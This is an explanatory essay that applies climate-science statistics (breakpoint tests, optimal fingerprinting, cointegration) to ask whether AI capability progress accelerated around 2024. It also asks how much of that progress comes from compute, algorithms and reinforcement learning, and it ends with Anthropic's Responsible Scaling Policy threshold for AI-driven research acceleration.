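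To make the adjustment, Foster and Rahmstorf drew a smooth curve through the temperatures, with a window of about 20 years. They measured how closely the deviations from this curve followed independent records of El Niño, volcanic dust and sunspots, allowing for a delay of some months in each effect. They subtracted the estimated effects, drew a new curve through the adjusted data, and repeated the process until the results hardly changed.

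So removing known sources of variation changed the answer, rather than the different test or the extra year of data. As Foster told Carbon Brief, scientists had agreed that warming was faster than before but "couldn't prove that statistically". The adjustment reduced the noise and raised the estimate of recent warming, and both effects make the change in slope larger relative to its standard error. In HadCRUT, the rate after the breakpoint was 0.34°C a decade in the adjusted data, compared with 0.29°C in Beaulieu and colleagues' raw data.

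The adjustment is also the weakest part of the argument. *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen, 2026) calls it credible but imperfect, and points out that Foster and Rahmstorf's tests treat the estimated natural effects as if they were known exactly. The real confidence is therefore lower than 99%, though it is hard to say by how much. Without the hot final years, 2023 and 2024, only two of the five series reach 95% confidence. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told Live Science that he was less sure about an acceleration than about warming itself.

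Lenssen also looked at climate models, which on average show the warming rate rising from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C per decade in 2013–2025. Individual simulations vary so much that the ranges of trends for the two periods overlap. A real, physically expected acceleration can therefore be hard to see in the single history that scientists can observe.

A significant test can reject a constant rate without showing what kind of acceleration took place. Foster and Rahmstorf also fitted a smooth quadratic curve, which fit the data better than the straight line did, with over 98% confidence. But the quadratic gives a current warming rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade, while the line with a bend gives 0.34 to 0.42°C, so they can't both be right.

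Nobody appears to have published a comparable adjustment for AI capability scores. In principle, an analyst could remove the effects of known changes in scaffolds, inference budgets and test suites before looking for a breakpoint. Climate scientists can treat volcanoes as separate from the trend they are measuring, but larger inference budgets may be part of AI progress. An analyst who removed their effect would be testing whether the models themselves improved faster, not whether AI systems did.

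### The bend of April 2024

Ho and colleagues test for an acceleration in AI progress without using critical values. They flag one whenever the later slope is at least twice the earlier one, however uncertain the two slopes are. To find out how well this works, they simulated the whole measuring process. In a typical run, 600 models come out over ten years, each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and scores close to 0% or 100% are dropped. They then estimate the models' abilities from the remaining scores alone and check for an acceleration.

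Noise had the largest effect on how quickly the procedure detected an acceleration. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up. The size of the acceleration had little effect, and an eightfold speed-up took about as long to detect as a twofold one.

With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, whereas the earlier calculation for a monthly index required about a year of data on each side of the breakpoint. It is faster partly because the simulations include about 60 models a year, and partly because it is easy to set off. It gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would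 raise a 20% probability to about 40%. The simulated noise is also independent from model to model. If errors are correlated across real models, as they often are within a model family, false alarms could be even more common.

On the real scores, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below the alarm threshold of 2. Including data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the bend to mid-2024. Either ratio would be a large change in the pace of progress, and the difference between 1.95 and 2 is not statistically meaningful. The analysis lacks a standard error for the ratio, so nobody can say how often chance would produce one as large.

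The April 2024 date is also odd, because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, five months later. The shape of the fitted line may explain this. If progress both jumps and speeds up, a line that can bend but not jump will bend too early. This is because the old and new trends, when extended, cross before the jump. The time between the crossing and the jump equals the size of the jump divided by the change in slope. On the ECI, with slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of 3 points would make the bend 3/8 of a year, or four and a half months, too early. The early bend is therefore only weak evidence that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

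### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI instead tested which curve best predicts data not used to fit it. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

| Curve | Score y at time t | Pace of progress |
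|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with a breakpoint if the data justify it | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, depending on p |
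| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For the ECI, the first cutoff is June 2024. Epoch AI fits every curve to the models released up to then, predicts the later scores, and records the errors. It then adds one more model and repeats the process until it reaches the end of the data. The main criterion, which Epoch AI chose in advance, is the average error over the six months after each cutoff. A curve that is too flexible fits noise in the past data and predicts badly, so this method penalises overfitting without a table of critical values.

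On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a straight line predicted poorly, and separate trends for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an acceleration but could not determine a precise rate, because several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. Its conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

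WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the test may not measure the skills developers have been training for, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. It also notes that only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so the comparison may have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

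Epoch AI counts a curve among the best performers if it outperforms the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of the reruns that leave out part of the data. This measures how much the ranking depends on individual models, but not how often a steady trend would produce the same ranking by chance. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ranking is not a formal statistical test.

The three positive results are also less independent than they look, because they cover many of the same models and some mathematics benchmarks contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index. The winning curve has a further advantage because the people who chose the curves had seen the later data, even though the fits did not use it. In June 2024, no analyst outside the laboratories could have proposed a separate line for reasoning models.

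Nobody appears to have published a test of the ECI that searches for a breakpoint and uses a critical value that accounts for the search. The earlier comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models offers a rough check, though it divides models by type, not date. Their slopes differ by 5.9 standard errors if the noise is independent and by 2.1 if it follows a random walk. Searching for a breakpoint raises the threshold for significance to about 3, so the 2024 acceleration is clearly significant in the first case but not in the second. The case for a faster trend since 2024 is therefore strong, but it depends on the assumption that deviations from the trend fade.

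### Different futures from the same data

Whether growth sped up in 2024 is a separate question from whether it has kept speeding up since. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, deals mainly with the later period. It uses a Bayesian item response theory model to estimate the time horizons and their trend together, whereas METR estimates them in two steps. The model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

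It models the growth of ability, which is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon, as a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law or a curve that levels off. All four fit METR's newer task suite about equally well. The straight line gives the doubling time of 4.3 months mentioned earlier. But the four shapes give very different predicted dates for when models will complete very long tasks half the time.

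| Shape | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

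Even among the curves that reach 125-year tasks, the central forecasts of when they do so differ by two and a half years. In a fifth curve, ability becomes infinite on some date. The estimate of that date stayed almost exactly where the analyst's prior assumptions had put it, because the data contained no information about it.

METR researchers welcomed the analysis but disagreed with parts of it. One replied that METR's full data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. When the author added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the trend now had a visible kink that smooth curves don't follow well. The author did not test a line with a breakpoint, which is the explanation Epoch AI's comparison favours. The two results are compatible, because growth can change pace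 once in 2024 and then continue at a constant rate.

The replies also discussed the 80% time horizon, which the reanalysis put at about a tenth of METR's figure. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got about twice METR's figure. The results probably disagree because many task lengths are estimates. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time. The dispute is more about the trend's level than its slope, and by the author's calculation it shifts the forecasts by at most about a year.

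METR's results from November 2026 point toward the earlier dates. If models could complete tasks of about 40 hours in September and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours around April 2027. That is before the straight line's interval and near the early end of the quadratic's. But METR changed its tasks and analysis, so the new results can't show which curve the older data followed.

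### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau just as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where the time horizon's growth, measured in minutes, begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

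They also proposed a reason for the shape in their second model, where a time horizon is the product of two parts, one for the base model and one for reasoning, each following its own S-curve. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the total growing, so a series of S-curves looks like a single exponential as long as new breakthroughs arrive. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off.

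An S-curve is hard to rule out early because it starts out almost identical to an exponential. A logistic curve, the usual S-curve, falls below its early exponential path by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below that path at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below, or one doubling behind, at half the ceiling. METR's recent time-horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so the data can't reveal a ceiling until the time horizon reaches about half of it.

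Ge and colleagues' evidence for the inflection also depends on how they measured the fit. Their single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error is 16 minutes at a horizon of 160 minutes, but a fraction of a second at GPT-2's horizon. The comparison in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models, and it favours the curve that was fitted to minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

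Later models have exceeded the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of under two hours, so the ceiling should be about four hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that limit in the month the paper appeared. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. After METR corrected its method, the estimate fell to 12 hours, but the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours, still above the ceiling.

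The two-part model allows more growth. At METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, the frontier time horizon would have reached about six hours by July 2026, when the two forecasts separate. By then both parts are past their inflection points, so each can at most double again, and the time horizon must stay below about 24 hours. METR's September estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is well above that limit. Changes in METR's tasks could account for some of the gap, but the estimate would have to be about two-thirds too high for the true time horizon to fit under the limit, and the forecast levelled off well below it.

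The ECI shows no plateau either. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of the earlier trend. Progress could still follow an S-curve and level off later, since the early part of such a curve would look just like the present data.

The record is much weaker evidence that progress has sped up again. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and five more months at 14 points a year would give about 168, so Claude Fable 5.2's score is about 6 points above the trend. But Epoch AI changed its statistical method in the meantime, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 with no change to the model. If Claude Fable 5.2 gained as much from the new version, it is only about 3 points above the trend, or roughly two standard errors of a single score. People also noticed this score because it was a record. Showing a second acceleration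 would require several more models above the old trend line, all scored with the same version of the index.

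## Attributing progress to compute, algorithms and other causes

Breakpoint tests can suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024, but they can't show why. Developers were training larger models, improving their algorithms and data, letting models compute for longer before answering, and training them on tasks whose answers a computer can check. All these inputs grew over the same few years, so scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

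Climate scientists had the same problem separating the effects of greenhouse gases, air pollution, volcanoes and the Sun. Their main tool is optimal fingerprinting, which the physicist Klaus Hasselmann proposed in 1979.

### Optimal fingerprinting step by step

Different causes change the climate in different patterns. Greenhouse gases warm the surface and cool the upper atmosphere, while a brighter Sun would warm both. Scientists predict each pattern by running a climate model many times with only one cause changing. They average the runs to cancel most of the chance variation and call the result that cause's fingerprint.

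They then describe the observed changes as a sum of fingerprints plus noise:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + e.

Here y lists the observed temperature changes by region and period, each x is a fingerprint, and e is natural variation. The unknown multipliers β are the scaling factors. With the fingerprints as the columns of a matrix X, a weighted regression estimates them as

β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y.

The matrix C contains the variances of the noise and its covariances between places and times. Scientists estimate C from control runs. Weighting by its inverse gives noisy regions less influence and avoids counting one shared fluctuation twice.

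In an invented example with a single cause, a climate model predicts 1°C of warming in the tropics and 2°C in the Arctic. The observed warming is 0.9°C and 2.6°C, with noise of 0.1°C and 0.8°C. An unweighted regression gives a scaling factor of 1.22, mostly because of the noisy Arctic value. A weighted regression, which counts that value less, gives 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.11.

The interval excludes zero, so scientists count the cause as detected. It also includes one, which means the effect is about as large as the climate model predicted. An interval from 0.3 to 0.6 would mean that the cause has an effect, but a smaller one than the model predicted.

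*Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations reaffirms anthropogenic effect* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a recent version of the method to temperatures from 1951 to 2020. It used 696 five-year averages from 54 large areas and estimated the noise from 181 stretches of control runs, each 70 years long. The scaling factor for human influence was close to one and statistically distinguishable from zero, while the effect of natural causes was too small to detect.

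Multiplying each fingerprint by its scaling factor gives the warming due to that cause. Observed warming from 1850–1900 to 2010–2020 was 1.21°C, and Li and colleagues attributed 1.01 to 1.25°C to human influence. Greenhouse gases alone contributed 1.70 to 2.11°C, and particles from air pollution offset 0.42 to 0.89°C of that warming. These two opposing effects can't be distinguished from the global average alone.

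### McKitrick's criticism and the replies

In 2021, the economist Ross McKitrick challenged the statistical basis of the method's standard version, which Myles Allen and Simon Tett had published in 1999. Allen and Tett claimed that their regression met the conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem, which guarantees unbiased estimates with the smallest possible variance. McKitrick objected that they had left out the condition that the errors be unrelated to the fingerprints. If the analysis omits a cause whose pattern resembles one of the fingerprints, the regression attributes the missing cause's effect to that fingerprint.

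McKitrick also objected to taking the noise from climate models, because the significance test then depends on the models being right about natural variability. Allen and Tett had proposed a check that compares the regression's residuals with the noise in a second model. McKitrick argued that passing this check proves little because they had never stated precisely what it tests.

A group of statisticians replied in *A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies* (2022) that the method withstands much of the criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and estimate the real noise consistently. If the noise estimate is wrong, the scaling factors are still unbiased but no longer optimal. McKitrick complained in a blog post, *Climate attribution method overstates fingerprints of external forcing* (2023), that Allen and Tett themselves had not submitted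 a reply in two and a half years.

Later work supports McKitrick's criticism about precision. Li and colleagues call "optimal" a misnomer because the weights are themselves estimates, and they report that the older method's confidence intervals are too narrow. On the same data, the older method appeared to detect natural causes, but theirs did not. Both methods clearly detected the human influence, so the criticism weakened the claimed certainty much more than the main conclusion.

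The objection about missing causes is more serious for AI than for climate. Physics limits what can warm a planet, but there is no comparable list of everything that can improve a language model.

### Training compute as a series

Training compute is the easiest of AI's candidate causes to put a number on. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. Where a developer publishes the model's design, analysts count the operations:

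compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data.

Processing a training example takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the corrections to the parameters takes four more. For a language model, each token is an example, so training a model with 100 billion parameters once on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Analysts can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they typically achieve. OpenAI reported that ImageGPT, an early image model, took about 2,500 chip-days to train. At 125 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50%, so the 30% assumption alone could make the estimate too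 low by a factor of up to 1.7.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Estimates over short periods are much less certain. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated from two years of data that compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since February 2022, with an interval of 1.5- to 11.8-fold.

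Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs, which can't lengthen forever. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, but that the compute available to a run of fixed length grew by a factor of 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs therefore supplied about a quarter of the growth.

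An estimate of a single model's training compute can be far off. Epoch AI grades each estimate by whether it is 90% confident that the true value lies within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. GPT-4's estimate is in the least certain group because it relies on secondhand reports. Its interval runs from 31 times below the estimate to 31 times above it, a range of nearly 1,000-fold, which equals more than four years of growth in training compute at the current rate.

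Training compute is often hardest to estimate for the newest models. The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their largest systems. A 2026 Epoch AI overview still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Another year of growth at the trend rate would have produced a run five times as large. Such a run may not have happened, or its developer may not have published enough to identify it.

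Some companies don't disclose how much compute they use to train their models, which biases any comparison of compute with capability. If these companies train the largest models, the available data understate the growth of compute. If they also have the best algorithms, a sample that excludes them understates algorithmic progress.

Analysts can fill gaps in compute data by estimating a model's compute from its benchmark scores, but using those estimates to explain benchmark scores is circular. Epoch AI tells users to exclude the estimates from such analyses.

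Another substitute is a developer's total computing capacity, which Epoch AI has estimated for five companies since September 2026. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the method. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These totals also cover experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how much went into any one model.

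### Why time and compute are hard to separate

Suppose a model's score y depends on its training compute C and on everything else that improves with time t, such as algorithms:

y = a·ln C + b·t.

If compute grows steadily, then ln C = g·t + e, where g is the growth rate and e is how far a single training run departs from the trend. Substituting gives

y = (a·g + b)·t + a·e.

The slope of the trend reveals only the sum a·g + b. For fivefold growth, g is ln 5, or 1.61 a year. If the index rises by 14 points a year, all three of these explanations fit the trend equally well:

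| Gain from ten times the compute | Due to compute, points a year | Due to everything else, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 14 | 0 |
| 10 points | 7 | 7 |
| 0 points | 0 | 14 |

A regression can separate the effect of compute from the effect of date only to the extent that compute departs from its trend over time, and those departures are small. In the Epoch AI regression that estimated compute growth at 4.8 times a year, date alone explained 91% of the variation in log compute. When a regression includes both date and compute, a correlation this strong multiplies the variance of the estimated compute effect by 1/(1 − 0.91), or about 11. The standard error is then more than three times as large as it would be if compute and date were unrelated.

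Errors in the compute estimates also become part of e and distort the results further. Suppose the middle row of the table is true and real training runs typically depart from the trend by a factor of 2. If analysts know each run's compute to within a factor of 3, the regression estimate of compute's effect is only about half the true value, with 3.6 points a year attributed to compute and 10.4 to time. With estimates good only to within a factor of 10, the split is 1.4 points for compute and 12.6 for time. Poor data on compute therefore make algorithms look more important than they are.

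The opposite bias is also possible. Companies that can afford unusually large runs may also employ unusually good researchers, and a regression would then attribute the researchers' contribution to compute. Grok 4 is an exception to this pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked rivals' algorithmic improvements.

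The equation still rules out faster compute growth as the sole explanation of the acceleration. Even if compute had caused all of the non-reasoning models' 6 points a year, it would have had to grow about 43-fold a year to produce the reasoning models' 14 points by itself. That is far outside the interval of four to six.

Some progress may come from increased compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to success. When reinforcement learning makes up a small part of a training run, its compute can grow tenfold while the total barely changes. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, which it had released only months earlier.

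### Relationships that come only from shared trends

A strong correlation between compute and scores would not show that compute caused the progress. In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one on the other. The usual test found a significant relationship about three times out of four. Economists call this spurious regression. Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024) warn in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* that global temperature could appear significantly related to any steadily rising quantity, such as ice cream sales or the number of pet dogs.

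A common remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. If compute matters, models that used much more compute than their predecessors should also have improved more than usual. Comparing changes removes the shared trend, but in AI data it would leave only a few irregular changes, each containing errors from two compute estimates.

The other approach is to test for cointegration. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to a constant average, which unrelated random walks don't do. A regression between cointegrated series is reliable, and its estimates become precise unusually quickly as the record gets longer.

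Attribution studies regress rising observed temperatures on rising simulated ones, so they too could produce spurious results. Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022) examined this possibility in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?* Detection avoids the problem because its test assumes a climate without change and therefore without a trend. Attribution can still go wrong if a climate model is slightly wrong about some influence and the error accumulates over the years. The regression can then attribute part of one cause's effect to another.

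Cummins and colleagues proved that observed and simulated temperatures are cointegrated if the effects of different causes add up and the simulated influences have the right shape over time. They checked this on global temperatures from 1880 to 2014 and simulations from 13 climate models. For each model, they fitted the observations to the simulations and tested whether the leftover deviations kept returning to zero. All 13 test statistics, which ranged from −6.36 to −8.45, were below the −4.40 threshold for significance at the 1% level.

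Cummins and colleagues concluded that the attribution of global warming is very likely not spurious. All 13 tests passed by a wide margin, though they are not independent because they used the same observed temperatures. Cummins and colleagues also calculated uncertainties without using control runs, which avoids one of McKitrick's objections. Their estimates of warming due to greenhouse gases ranged from 0.93 to 1.47°C.

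Nobody appears to have published such a test for compute and AI capability. It would have little statistical power because the ECI has only 13 record-setting reasoning models, and developers have not disclosed the compute behind most of them. By comparison, Cummins and colleagues had 135 years of temperatures.

### Comparisons that can separate them

Analysts can separate the effect of compute from that of time by comparing models of different sizes from the same date. Developers often train a small, a medium and a large model with the same methods and similar data, so differences in score within such a family show the effect of compute directly. Comparing families from different years then shows how much less compute the newer one needs for the same score.

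Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress using Meta's LLaMA families. The result depends heavily on how much additional compute raises scores. Suppose a newer family scores 5 points higher at equal compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, the new methods reduce the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.2. If it adds only 5 points, they reduce it by a factor of 10. A lower estimate of compute's effect therefore raises the estimate of algorithmic progress.

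Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute spent on the larger one. Synthetic training data cause the same problem. Developers can use compute to produce better data, so compute and data are not entirely separate causes.

In 2026, Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, adjusting for release date and developer. They attributed 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more, and the compute efficiency of models from a single company could differ by a factor of more than 40. The 80–90% figure applies to differences between models, not to the movement of the whole frontier over time.

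The strongest evidence comes from controlled retraining, in which researchers train the same model with and without an innovation and measure the difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports small experiments of this kind. An earlier estimate had put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. The innovations tested in the experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and including others from the literature brought the total to less than 100.

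The researchers closed most of the gap by varying the scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves little compute over the older LSTM design in small models but a great deal in large ones. Allowing for this, the researchers could explain a factor of 6,930. If a hypothetical innovation's saving grew with the fourth root of compute, a threefold saving at 10²⁰ operations would become 30-fold at 10²⁴.

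When compute and algorithms interact like this, asking how much of the progress is due to each is partly meaningless, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The transformer and the extra compute would each have achieved much less without the other. Optimal fingerprinting can't handle this interaction either because, as *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) points out, it relies critically on the effects of different causes adding up. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether algorithmic gains vary with scale, so they assumed that the gains are the same at every scale.

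### How much is due to each cause

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Ho's later paper with different co-authors, the source of the LLaMA comparison, found somewhat faster progress but was broadly consistent with this estimate.

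If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the product of compute and efficiency, these rates can be converted into each factor's share of progress. The table combines the 2024 estimate and its interval with fivefold yearly growth in compute.

| Time for the required compute to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share due to algorithms | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | 27% | 73% |
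| 8 months | 2.8× | 39% | 61% |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 51% | 49% |

Compute accounts for the larger share in most of this range, but the figures are based on the assumptions that efficiency has kept improving at its earlier pace and that gains don't depend on scale. They also cover only the steady trend before 2024, so they don't show why it became steeper.

Prices provide separate evidence of algorithmic progress. In 2025, a team led by Hans Gundlach calculated that the price of achieving a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the team put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The range is so wide that there may not be a single rate of algorithmic progress. Prices also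 reflect the cost of running models, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training.

These estimates usually count better data as part of algorithmic progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that better data account for most of that progress, because developers now filter their training text carefully and generate much of it with other models. The argument is plausible, but nobody outside the leading companies could afford to test it, because that would require training old designs on new data and new designs on old data at the scale of frontier models.

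Compute used at the time of answering is another large contributor. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord compared models with and without long reasoning on three benchmarks and concluded that most of the gain came from longer answers, with less from better reasoning at equal length. His comparison covered few models, and reinforcement learning helps make long answers useful, so the effects of training and answer length interact.

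Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better use of the hardware must account for much of the difference.

The evidence supports a large role for both compute and better methods, but not a precise division between them. The disagreements are mostly about definitions: whether to explain progress at the frontier or differences between models, at what scale to measure an innovation, and whether to count longer answers as progress in the models.

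### Fingerprints of causes in AI scores

Hasselmann's idea suggests comparing progress across many kinds of task instead of explaining a single index. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so it should improve performance in mathematics and programming more than in other work. A general gain, such as one from more training compute, should appear in every kind of task. No published study appears to have run a fingerprint regression on these patterns, but existing results allow a rough one.

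The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an unusually clean comparison in January 2025 with two models, V3 and R1, built on the same pretrained base. R1 was given extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek reported the scores below, and the gains are converted to log-odds.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 1.8 |
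| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 0.6 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 0.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% | 0.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% | −0.2 |

We can set the general fingerprint to 1 on every test, and the reinforcement-learning fingerprint to 1 on the first three tests and 0 on the rest. If the noise is independent and equally large across tests, the regression gives a general gain of 0.2 (95% interval −0.2 to 0.6) and an additional gain on mathematics and programming of 1.3 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.9). Only the second interval excludes zero, as expected under the reinforcement-learning explanation.

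The division between the groups is a judgement, since DeepSeek also trained R1 on science questions. Moving GPQA into the first group lowers the additional gain to 1.1 and widens its interval to 0.3 to 2.0, which still excludes zero. A ceiling on the easier tests doesn't explain the pattern either, because factual recall scores had plenty of room to improve but hardly did.

R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, so the fingerprint reflects the combined effect of reinforcement learning and extra computation. Separating them would require giving both models the same computation budget. This regression can also test only whether a coefficient differs from zero. Climate scientists can also test whether it equals one, meaning the effect is as large as predicted, because climate models predict the size of each effect. To do the same for AI, a developer would first have to measure the expected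 gain in controlled training runs.

The DeepSeek comparison explains a jump between two models, whereas the claim about 2024 is that growth became faster and stayed faster. Evidence on growth rates is mixed. The three measures on which growth sped up in Epoch AI's comparison consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which fits the prediction, but growth did not speed up on WeirdML, which is also a programming test.

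METR's July 2025 comparison of domains also fits a general gain better. Time horizons were doubling every two to six months on most of the benchmarks it examined, including visual computer use. But developers also train models on computer use with reinforcement learning, because a program can often check whether the task succeeded. Work without automatic checks, such as judging arguments or designing research, would provide a better test, but few long data series cover such work.

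The choice of tests matters more than their number. Suppose each test has noise of 1.5 points. With nine tests of checkable work and one of other work, the standard error of the extra gain on checkable work over other work is about 1.6 points. With five of each, it falls to 0.9. It is therefore very hard to distinguish a general gain from a specialised one using an index made mostly of mathematics and programming tests.

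Companies adopted reasoning training at different times. If it caused the acceleration, each company's scores should have started rising faster when that company switched, whereas an industry-wide cause would have affected all companies at once. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, which would need several models from each company before and after its switch.

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that developers could not keep increasing compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every few months. Within about a year, it would make up much of total training compute and could then grow only as fast as the total, so progress from this source might slow. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the ECI was growing by 14 points a year. Either the limit came later than predicted or other causes of progress offset the slowdown, possibly including the help that AI systems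 now give the researchers who build them.

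## The test of acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic needs to estimate that help because one of its safety commitments depends on it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy states which safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. One threshold in the policy concerns a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives two ways to cross this threshold, as it stood in April 2026. Either AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automating research could dramatically accelerate progress, for example by doubling its pace.

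A doubling counts only if AI caused it. If progress sped up because Anthropic hired thousands of people, the company would not have crossed the threshold. The rule therefore requires Anthropic to detect an acceleration and attribute it to AI. Anthropic checks for an acceleration first, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. This check can miss AI's effect if the series is too short to reveal a real acceleration, or if AI speeds progress up while another input, such as the growth of compute, slows down.

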